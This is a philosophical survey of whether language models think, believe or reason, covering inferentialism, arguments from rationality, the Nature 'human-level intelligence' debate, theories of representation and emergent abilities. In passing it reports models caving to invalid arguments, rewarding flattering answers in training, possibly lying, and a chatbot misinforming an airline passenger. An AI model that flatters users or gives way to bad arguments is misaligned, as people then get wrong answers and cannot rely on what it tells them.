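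Brandom was more open-minded about computers, and saw no reason in principle why they couldn't become thinkers. He thought it would be easier for a computer to join human conversation, whose words already have meanings, than for a group of computers to give meaning to messages among themselves. He saw the biggest technical obstacle as reasoning like the sailor's, in which a new fact can undermine a good inference. Nobody can check an inference against everything they know, so a reasoner has to ignore most of its beliefs until one of them becomes relevant. Brandom wasn't sure that neural networks would be any good at this. Today's chatbots are good at it, at least in simple cases. They will say that Tweety can probably fly if told that Tweety is a bird, and take it back when told that Tweety is a penguin. It is less clear whether a model that takes back a claim was ever committed to it.

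### Sentences shaped like reasons

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends that paper's claim that language models don't understand language because they take no part in giving and asking for reasons. He argues from Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one. A planet's path fits the law of gravity, but the planet isn't obeying anything and can't make a mistake. Sambrotta thinks a model's output fits the rules of inference in much the same way. He says that adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a claim and having to put it right, whereas developers who train a model only fit it to statistical patterns in how words occur together.

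He accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but he regards this as simulated assertion. He considers two more generous descriptions. A model might speak for someone else, as a press officer does, but in an ordinary chat nobody can say for whom. Or it might be like a small child who has partly learned the rules. He rejects this too, because he thinks the model has learned different rules, about which tokens go together. He prefers a comparison with make-believe, in which users treat the output as if a responsible speaker had produced it.

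The weak point in Sambrotta's argument is his claim about what models have learned, because training on tokens doesn't settle whether a model can infer. His better argument is that nobody holds the model itself to what it says. *If God Looked Into AIs* argues that a model can learn to follow rules of inference only to the extent that people hold it accountable for what it produces.

Sparrow and Flenady think that people can't do this. They argue that speakers are responsible for what they assert, and that machines can't assert anything because they can't be responsible for anything. Unless a person vouches for a machine's output, it is like the squawk of Brandom's parrot. We may find that the machine is usually right, as we do with a measuring instrument, but we can't blame it when it is wrong. A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate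 a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Sparrow and Flenady deny that machines can be responsible because, they argue, responsibility requires something that could feel remorse and that we could punish. They add that we can recognise such feelings only in an expressive face and body. That may be true of moral blame, but making a claim seems to require less. A six-year-old who says that the shop must be shut because it's Sunday has given a reason, and her father can talk her out of it, although nobody would yet hold her morally responsible for much. Sparrow and Flenady also object that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light. But driverless cars stop at red lights, and developers can connect a language model to machines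 that act.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) argues that a model's abilities are irrelevant to whether it is committed to anything. To be committed, on this account, is to have a position in a practice whose members challenge one another, impose sanctions and withdraw trust. Fenoglio concludes that no benchmark could show that a model is committed to anything, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. Defining commitment this way means that no evidence about behaviour could count against his conclusion, but it also makes the conclusion less relevant to whether models think. For example, when California's Supreme Court ruled in 1854 that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white defendants, those witnesses lost their standing in court but not their ability to reason. Fenoglio could answer that they still held one another to account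 elsewhere. But then machines that held one another to account might also count as committed, as Brandom allowed.

### Whether playing the game is enough

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also starts from Brandom, but argues that an AI system belongs among reasoners if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. He denies that the complexity of neural networks disqualifies them. This seems right, since people can reason with one another without knowing how each other's brains work.

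Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, even find norms in post-training, because human raters judge some answers to be better than others. They admit that Brandom's theory fits awkwardly with neural networks, which don't process language in units of whole words and sentences. The ratings are also a poor match for Brandom's norms, which are about what follows from what. A rater who prefers the more flattering of two answers teaches the model a different kind of norm.

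If Marchettoni is right, we need to know how well models play. A player has to keep commitments over time, as a person who makes a promise is still bound by it in later conversations. Within a conversation, a model's earlier claims stay in the text it reads, so it can stay consistent with them. But the same weights serve many conversations at once, and the model may generate arguments for a theory in one and against it in another. If the commitments belong to the model, it often contradicts itself, and if they belong to the conversation instead, they end when the user closes the window, unless the software saves notes for later.

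A player also has to repair contradictions. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested this by treating a model's opening position as a set of commitments. Muhammad first pushed the model into using morally loaded terms, then told it to assume an empirical finding that clashed with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but did not clearly withdraw what it had said. Muhammad concludes that current models' explanations are tools for human reasoning, and that the models are not yet clearly participants in it. Two probes of one system are weak evidence about models in general, but researchers could use the same method to gather more.

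Researchers can also study entitlement. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far the strength of a model's wording exceeds the support for its claims. The danger is that readers will use an overstated claim as a premise, and the speaker will never have to answer for the conclusions they draw from it.

Developers can make a model more consistent, better at correcting its errors and more likely to make well-supported claims. But people decide whether to hold it responsible, so the dispute could continue even over a model that never contradicted itself. Sceptics would then have to explain why responsibility is necessary for thinking, and not just for being a speaker others can rely on.

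### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, also connect thought with reasons, but they are concerned with how a thinker responds to its evidence, not with its standing among other speakers. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because its premises imply that a ChatGPT that thought would be both rational and not rational. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) spell out the definitions. A rational thinker makes mostly correct inferences, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion.

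The first premise is compatible with the many errors that psychologists have found in human reasoning. To defend it, Stoljar and Zhang imagine an individual who never responds correctly to evidence. They think it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an extraordinarily irrational one.

They base the second premise on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word "Paris" to say something about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" is about the word. They argue that any evidence ChatGPT may have concerns words, for example that "France" often comes after "Paris is in", and so doesn't support a conclusion about where a city is. If ChatGPT's conclusions are also about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would be reasoning only about tokens.

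However, the reply to Bender and Koller that text mirrors the world also applies here. If a hundred guidebooks contain the sentence "Paris is in France", that is a good reason to believe it. It also isn't obvious that a model's evidence is about tokens. When a friend tells you that the shop is shut, the sound reaches you as vibrations in your ear, but you learn about the shop. Stoljar and Zhang need to show that a model's beliefs would be about tokens, and that tokens aren't merely the means by which it receives information.

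Gottlieb and colleagues attack the first premise instead. They argue that an irrational thinker makes incorrect inferences and that inferring is a kind of thinking, so if ChatGPT is irrational, it thinks. An incorrect inference is still an inference, unlike "kosher bacon", which isn't bacon. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made none. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that very different theories of inference agree on this, including Buckner's, which allows animals to infer by recognising similar situations. His example is lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. Gottlieb and colleagues add a storm that leaves the sand slightly too shallow to trap a giraffe. The lioness attacks anyway and the giraffe kicks her in the head, but she has still made an inference.

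This doesn't quite answer Stoljar and Zhang, who describe someone who gets nothing right. We can recognise a pupil's mistake in arithmetic because most of what she writes makes sense. If she answered every sum with an unrelated word, her teacher might reasonably doubt that she was doing arithmetic at all. Thinking may therefore require some success at inference. The argument would then depend on the claim that models hardly ever respond correctly to evidence about the world, which is much harder to defend.

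### Thinking only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world. They suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate, but they don't believe that models are irrational. Someone who hears the word "unscrupulous" and thinks of lawyers is associating, because the first thought sets off the second without being a reason for it.

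To tell association from inference, Gottlieb and colleagues look at what can change a step from one thought to another. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish treated with lye, may feel sick whenever they smell it again. Explaining that the sickness came from poison, not the lutefisk itself, won't help. But two kinds of training might. In extinction, one thing keeps occurring without the other, as when a bell that used to come before food keeps ringing without any food. Counterconditioning replaces one side of the association with something of opposite value, such as something unpleasant instead of something pleasant. If only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change a step, Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that it is probably associative. They then go through four ways of changing what a trained model does.

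They classify further pretraining as extinction. For example, a model trained only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always continue "sleep" with "furiously". If it then trained on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it would switch to something like "peacefully".

Fine-tuning on human ratings counts as counterconditioning. If a model tells users "that's a stupid question" and raters give this a low score, training makes the reply less likely, much as a shock collar discourages a dog from leaving the yard. The comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything, only that the low score discourages the behaviour.

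A user can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At a higher temperature, a model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is might sometimes answer "In France". Gottlieb and colleagues set this method aside because it doesn't act on any particular step of thought. If surgeons implanted electrodes that made you think of food whenever you did mathematics, we would learn nothing about whether your earlier thoughts were inferences.

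Chatting is the remaining case, and they admit it is the difficult one. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, apparently by finding the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like learning and not much like association, but they deny that the model is responding to reasons. They argue that you can respond to a reason only if you believe it, and that a model's weights hold whatever beliefs it has. Since the weights don't change during a chat, nothing a user types can become a belief. They also consider whether a message might work by directing the model's attention. On the theory they use, attention is rational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so we would have to know whether the model infers before we could tell whether its attention is rational.

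The answer depends on this last case, because how someone learned a step doesn't show what kind of step it is. A pupil learns long division through practice and marks, which reward some answers and discourage others, but she ends up with a method. The case matters even more to anyone who accepts Brandom's account. If concepts get their content from their role in inference, a mind that could only associate would, like the parrot, have no concept of Paris or of France to associate.

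### When an argument changes the answer

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. A model says the ball costs ten cents. The user points out that the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself, and the model changes its answer to five cents. The model's answer changed in response to an argument, whereas no argument could change how lutefisk smells to the person who can't stand it.

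Gottlieb and colleagues would say that the model hasn't acquired a belief, because its weights are the same as before. But they count passing judgements as thoughts too, and a conversation changes the vectors that the network computes while the text remains in its context window. If you mention that your train leaves at six, the model can use that fact much later, when you ask what time to pack. A functionalist has good reason to call that a temporary belief. Similarly, Henry Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still follow a conversation and reason about what he had just heard. So responding to a reason doesn't seem to require storing it permanently.

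Their point about attention is also a problem for their own argument that models only associate. That argument depends on the assumption that reasons never change what a model does. If we can't tell whether a message works as a reason until we know whether the model infers, we can't assume that.

Still, a changed answer is little evidence that a model responds to reasons if any objection would have changed it. Boshi Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT often abandoned correct solutions when a user pressed an invalid argument. A fairer test would use good and bad arguments of the same length and confidence, and check whether only the good ones change the model's answer. It would also check whether the model revises its other claims to match. If an earlier answer stated that ten balls would cost a dollar, the model should now correct that to fifty cents without being asked.

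## The view that current models already think, fully or in part

Some researchers believe that models have already shown enough ability to settle the question. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the best-known argument of this kind in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*. They answer yes, but their claim is about intelligence. Crediting models with beliefs or thoughts requires a further argument, which several philosophers have offered.

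### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and his three colleagues, who work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost every cognitive task that a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think it's enough to rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

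Chen and colleagues want to judge machines as people judge one another. We infer that a coworker understands her work from what she says and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head, because intelligence is the best explanation of so many different successes. They think the same inference applies to a model with a similar record.

Erika Johnson, who described the article for UC San Diego, lists three tiers of evidence. The first, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues said that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. Later in 2026, models found new mathematical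 proofs, which are relevant to the third tier.

On their view, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or outperform people. This answers the objection that models make things up, since people have false memories. They answer the objection that models need far more examples than a child does by comparing chess masters: one who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a single year. The chess answer works only if intelligence depends on what a system can do now, so it won't persuade anyone whose definition includes efficient learning.

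Their answers to three other objections are less secure. They answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by arguing that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. They call the demand for a body human-centred. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because their own definition is about what humans can do. He is right about the wording. They could count only tasks that involve no movement, but that would narrow the claim.

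Critics also say that models lack goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare a model to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replied that a general intelligence must work out for itself what is worth doing in open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task. This reply doesn't show that the Oracle would be unintelligent, but people spend a lot of thought on what to do with their time, and it is odd to leave that off a list of cognitive tasks.

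Finally, some critics say that current models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Most researchers who look for world models mean something inside the network. A system might get such predictions right without it, and Searle's man in the Chinese room could also answer questions of this kind.

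### Real and simulated intelligence

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they have to prove. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and concludes that the yellow metal he has found must be gold, though pyrite would also fit that definition. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Mathematics and science normally result from this capacity, but something that lacks it might imitate the results.

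Whether his charge succeeds depends on what the article is meant to show. If intelligence is just the ability to solve many kinds of problem, a system that reliably solves them is intelligent and doesn't merely appear to be, so the charge fails. But if the question is whether models have concepts and reason with them, good performance is only evidence, and defining intelligence by tasks can't settle it. The article therefore makes a good case that current models are intelligent, and a much weaker case that they think.

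Feser also says we already know that AI is only a simulation. However good a stage magician's tricks become, we know that they aren't real magic, because we know that he uses sleight of hand. Similarly, Feser argues, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. But sleight of hand can't be magic because magic, by definition, doesn't work by ordinary means. The definition of reasoning includes no such condition. Neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, and people reason anyway. (Feser has argued elsewhere that the human intellect is immaterial, so this wouldn't move him, but many sceptics about AI don't share that view.)

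The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection on both blogs. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference must take account of everything else we know. In a grocery shop, a quick look is usually enough to tell that something is fruit, but not if you know that lots of people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, when a model does well in conversation, we know that a large team of engineers built it, whereas a human brain produces a person's answers.

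Maudlin also uses Block's gigantic table of replies, which shows that behaviour can't guarantee intelligence. But the table isn't a serious explanation of what ChatGPT does, because no computer could store it. Maudlin's point about fruit is harder to answer. If a teenager wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that she can do many easier things, because we know roughly which human abilities go together. We know much less about which abilities go together in a model, so we can infer less when a model wins the same medal. To strengthen the inference, researchers would have to learn more about how models produce their answers.

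### What ChatGPT represents

Goldstein and Levinstein use evidence of this kind in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and then whether models are disposed to act in the ways that beliefs and desires explain. They argue that models meet five conditions for representation, drawn from competing philosophical theories.

The first is that a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. By applying probes to a model trained only on lists of Othello moves, researchers could identify, with few errors, which pieces were where on the board.

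The second condition, which comes from Jerry Fodor, is that the state must affect what the system does, because a probe might find information that the model never uses. Suppose a model has read "I ate these" and researchers change its internal record of "these" from plural to singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that record. Such interventions have worked for grammar and for Othello.

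Fodor also required representations to interact roughly as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. The evidence that models meet this requirement is more mixed. Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick found that when GPT-4 judged whether an object was a mop, the object's structure and how someone used it mattered more than why it was made, as is true when people judge. But Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of mops. Goldstein and Levinstein also report that the Othello model may rely on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

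According to structural theories, a representation must mirror the relations among the things it represents, as a map does. GPT-3 was trained only on text, but once it was given examples matching words for reds to numerical colour codes, it could match words for blues to their codes too. The relations among colour words in GPT-3 must therefore have resembled the relations among colours. Shared structure can't be enough for representation, though, because quite different things can have the same structure.

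The last condition is about a state's origins. A toad has a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and evolution kept it because it helped toads catch flies. According to teleosemantic theories, that history is why the state represents such things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a similar way. One objection, which Coelho Mollo and Millière raise about pretraining, is that training selects only for tracking text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. This reply is reasonable, since the heart's function is to pump blood even though natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction.

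They conclude that there is strong evidence that models represent the world. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may also meet some of the conditions to some degree, though less fully than models do. Having representations is therefore not enough for having beliefs.

### Beliefs, desires and action

Most theories of belief require beliefs to have some connection with both action and desire, since a belief leads to action only in combination with a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein examine two kinds of theory. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal representation that plays the right part in producing behaviour.

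Coding agents provide the most impressive evidence. They break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a particular file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: the user sets the goal, the agent usually starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its tendencies come from several sources with no clear order of priority. The first seems the least serious, because people can also want to achieve goals that others set for them, as when a removal man wants to get a customer's piano upstairs.

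They think instability may be the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that what models say is sometimes a poor guide to what they do as agents. If behaviour varies too much, no set of goals explains it.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. The beliefs and desires would then exist, but they would belong to millions of short-lived agents rather than to ChatGPT. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, and inconsistent answers are evidence of lying. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, so this reply needs to let us predict what a model will say.

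They call the behavioural evidence that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires suggestive, but leave the question open. They expect representationalists to have an easier time answering it, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but not everything inside a living brain.

### Cappelen and Dever's case for a full mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that philosophers should start from something much simpler than theories of representation. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If you ask it for the capital of France, it tells you, and if you point out that it has named the wrong author of a book, it admits the mistake. Cappelen and Dever take these as observations and add some links between mental states:

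- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

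In "Going Whole Hog", Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, a claim they call the Whole Hog Thesis. They start from its behavior, such as answering questions, and argue through links between mental capacities, for example that answering a question implies knowledge and knowledge implies belief. They set consciousness aside and don't rely on functionalism, because they think these links are reasonable whichever theory of mind is correct.

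They also describe two mistakes sceptics make. One is to move from "ChatGPT predicts text" to "ChatGPT just predicts text", which is close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. The other is to treat poor performance as proof that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and wander off mid-conversation, but nobody doubts that they have minds.

Both points are fair, but the positive argument depends on what "answer" means. A talking clock answers you when you press its button and it tells you the time. ChatGPT obviously answers questions in that sense, but this doesn't show that it has knowledge or intentions. If answering means what a person does, then it plausibly does involve knowledge and intentions, but a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT doing it. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't need brain scans or a theory of mind to see that other people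 answer us. However, some users in the 1960s felt that they could see understanding in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own sentences into questions. ChatGPT can handle far longer questioning than ELIZA could, so the observation is some evidence that it answers as a person does.

Conversely, if ChatGPT turned out to have no goals, that would be a reason to doubt that it answers questions in the full sense. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about goals inconclusive, so a simple observation can hardly settle whether ChatGPT has the related capacities.

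### Attempts to explain the behaviour away

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box. People designed models to predict tokens, and he says this known mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour. He argues that to establish that a machine was intelligent, someone would have to show that its mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

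No machine could pass this test, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. The test also implies, oddly, that if neuroscientists one day explained everything a brain does, we would have no reason to call anyone intelligent. Vannacci is right that we know more about where models came from, but that supports Maudlin's advice to use all the evidence, not the conclusion that there is nothing left to explain.

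Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, had already examined arguments like his, which they call etiological because they appeal to the causes of a model's behaviour. According to some of these arguments, mental states are superfluous once we know about the training or the arithmetic. This works only if the mental and mechanical explanations compete and the mechanical one is better. Often they don't compete. For example, a man's neurons and his belief that it was raining both explain why he opened his umbrella. The mechanical explanation also isn't always better. "It predicts the next token" fits every possible output, so we can't use it to work out which problems a model will solve.

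Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of feelings. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain could describe pain whether or not it felt any, so for these reports the training plausibly does compete with the feeling as an explanation.

According to other etiological arguments, a model can't have a certain kind of mental state because it has the wrong history. The "stochastic parrots" paper, for example, says that a model never learned by sharing thoughts with a listener. Someone who argues this way has to show both that models lack the required history and that a mind requires it, and the second claim usually depends on a disputed theory.

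The other debunking strategy that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss starts from failures. If a pupil scores well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Critics reason the same way when a model solves a puzzle but fails a slightly altered version. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the reasoning but warn that failures can have other causes. People often say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions. A failure is evidence against an ability only if lacking that ability is the best explanation of the failure.

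### The intentional stance and role play

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs without first deciding what must be inside the believer. You take the "intentional stance" towards something when you assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Most people play against a chess computer this way, assuming that it wants to win and has noticed their undefended queen. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs.

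He denied that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction. He imagined a Martian who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian could predict this only through an enormous calculation, and would be baffled that the human did it so easily. The human has noticed a real pattern, which is still there when someone knows all the physics. This is another reason to reject Vannacci's argument.

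Dennett's intentional stance works fairly well on chatbots. If you tell one that you are vegetarian and ask for a dinner menu, you can predict that it will leave out meat. The stance works less well when rewording a question changes the answer. The main objection to Dennett is that his standard for having beliefs is too easy to meet, since a chess computer meets it too.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) compares three ways of treating such successes. On the "mindless machines" view, talk of a model's beliefs is false and inappropriate. The paper rejects a common argument for this view by using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information processing: what a system computes, what procedure it uses and what physically carries it out. A description at one level doesn't replace the others, so describing a model's arithmetic doesn't rule out a psychological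 description.

Still, some mental concepts depend on internal processes. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they do well at tasks such as rotating objects in the mind. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. The paper calls such concepts "deep" and counts nausea among them. Belief and desire are relatively "shallow", because people usually attribute them from lasting patterns in behaviour.

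The second view is that a chatbot only plays a role. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended thinking of chatbots this way in 2023, though they were cautious about what lies behind the role. This view can explain some strange claims. For example, when Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its offices, the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

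But an actor has real intentions, which explain why the character behaves consistently. If nothing in a model has intentions, the role-play view needs another explanation for the model's consistency. One candidate is the human writing in the training data. The paper compares this to exquisite corpse, the Surrealists' game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it, and nobody intends the result. According to the paper, the comparison fits base models better than today's assistants, which maintain one character, take in new information and work with other agents. A sceptic could attribute the assistants' consistency to post-training, but if post-training produces states that store new information and guide what the model does next, a functionalist would call at least some of them beliefs.

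The paper leans most toward the third view, that models are "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else, though it doesn't claim to prove this. It sets aside consciousness and the question of what gives a model's states their content.

### Thinking in degrees or kinds

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, argues that the question is badly framed because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so current models have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is a good objection to the article's headline, since a model can be far ahead of most people at one task and behind a child at another. But it doesn't apply to narrower questions, such as whether a model has beliefs.

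Some researchers have replaced the yes-or-no question about intelligence with a scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a 2023 framework that gives a system separate grades for how well it does its tasks and how many kinds of task it can do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) warns that better scores don't show that a system meets all the requirements of general intelligence, because existing tests don't cover them all.

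Belief can also come in degrees, even in people. A person with Capgras delusion is convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but may not work out what else would have to be true, such as who made the switch and why. The philosopher Andy Egan suggested that such delusions are halfway between believing and imagining. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses his idea to place states along several dimensions, including how far they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other states in reasoning. A chess computer's states concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost every subject people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions. But what the model learns in a conversation often disappears afterwards. On this view, a language model's states can be closer to human beliefs than a chess computer's are, but still differ from them.

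Models' thinking could also differ from human thinking in kind. Insects and vertebrates both see, although their light-sensitive cells work differently. A biologist who studies only vertebrates may define vision by the vertebrate mechanism, but one who studies all animals needs a broader definition. Similarly, some psychologists treat the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs as part of human belief. Models probably lack this discomfort, but they might still have something that belongs with human belief in a broader category.

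Grzankowski and colleagues defend a version of this idea that they call "modest inflationism". They use "F-belief", after Fodor, for an internal state that represents something and has the causal role of a belief, whatever else human beliefs involve. They argue that a model with such states has something genuinely mental, though less rich than what people have. They recognise that this might be true only because of how they defined the term. They reply that the definition picks out a real kind of state, which is plausible if F-beliefs explain behaviour in both people and models. They are much more cautious about consciousness, which they think requires more than current models have.

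Others prefer a new term. In 2024 Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that models have "instrumental knowledge", as distinct from ordinary human knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Goddu and colleagues rejected even this, replying that models don't know anything in the human sense and that saying otherwise is dangerous because it misleads people about the technology's limits. The risk of misleading people is a good reason to choose words carefully, but a word can mislead people about a model's limits even if the model has the state the word describes.

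## Whether the abilities of language models are emergent

LaMDA's ability to explain jokes impressed Agüera y Arcas partly because nobody had built it to do that. Researchers often call abilities like this "emergent", but they use the word in different senses. Some mean that the ability appears suddenly once models reach a certain size. Others mean that developers never trained the model to have it. Complexity scientists mean that the network has acquired a new internal organisation that explains the ability. Evidence for one kind of emergence is not necessarily evidence for another.

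### Sudden jumps with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, because scores stay close to what guessing would produce until models are large enough, and then rise sharply.

The best-known example is the addition of three-digit numbers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that versions of GPT-3 with up to about 6 billion weights got no more than 1% of these sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The average loss on ordinary text fell smoothly as the models grew. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single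 day than for a season. Three-digit sums make up a tiny part of all text, so a model can improve at them abruptly without much effect on its average loss.

Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than guessing without any major change of design. However, a much smaller version of PaLM also did better than guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, though both were larger than it, perhaps because it had better training data. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that the size at which an ability appears can differ between models.

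### How the measure can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent,

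probability of a correct answer = p⁵

| Probability of getting each token right | Probability of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

A model family that improves steadily at predicting single tokens can therefore seem to jump from failure to competence. Counting the incorrect tokens in each answer would instead show the smaller models improving all along. LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that long answers must go wrong, and both arguments depend on the false assumption that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this, but they need only a rough approximation, and the scores they measured fell with answer length about as the formula predicts.

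Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. The cause is the scoring cut-off. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks for giving the right one a probability of 0.49 and full marks for giving it 0.51.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens, performance improved fairly smoothly instead of jumping. When they marked whole answers but used many more questions, even the small models scored above zero. A test of 100 questions will usually miss an ability to get one in a thousand right. They also found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

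"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes an apparent jump in ability that the researchers created on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the error shrank steadily as the networks got larger. But when they counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly.

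Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, that bigger models perform better, but he and his colleagues had no evidence that the whole exceeds its parts. The paper makes the more cautious argument that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, and it doesn't rule out that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Partial credit can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is out by 7,000. Someone using a model for accounts needs the whole answer to be right, and by that standard models may well go from useless to useful over a fairly small range of sizes. This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because a sudden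 gain in usefulness doesn't require a sudden change in the network.

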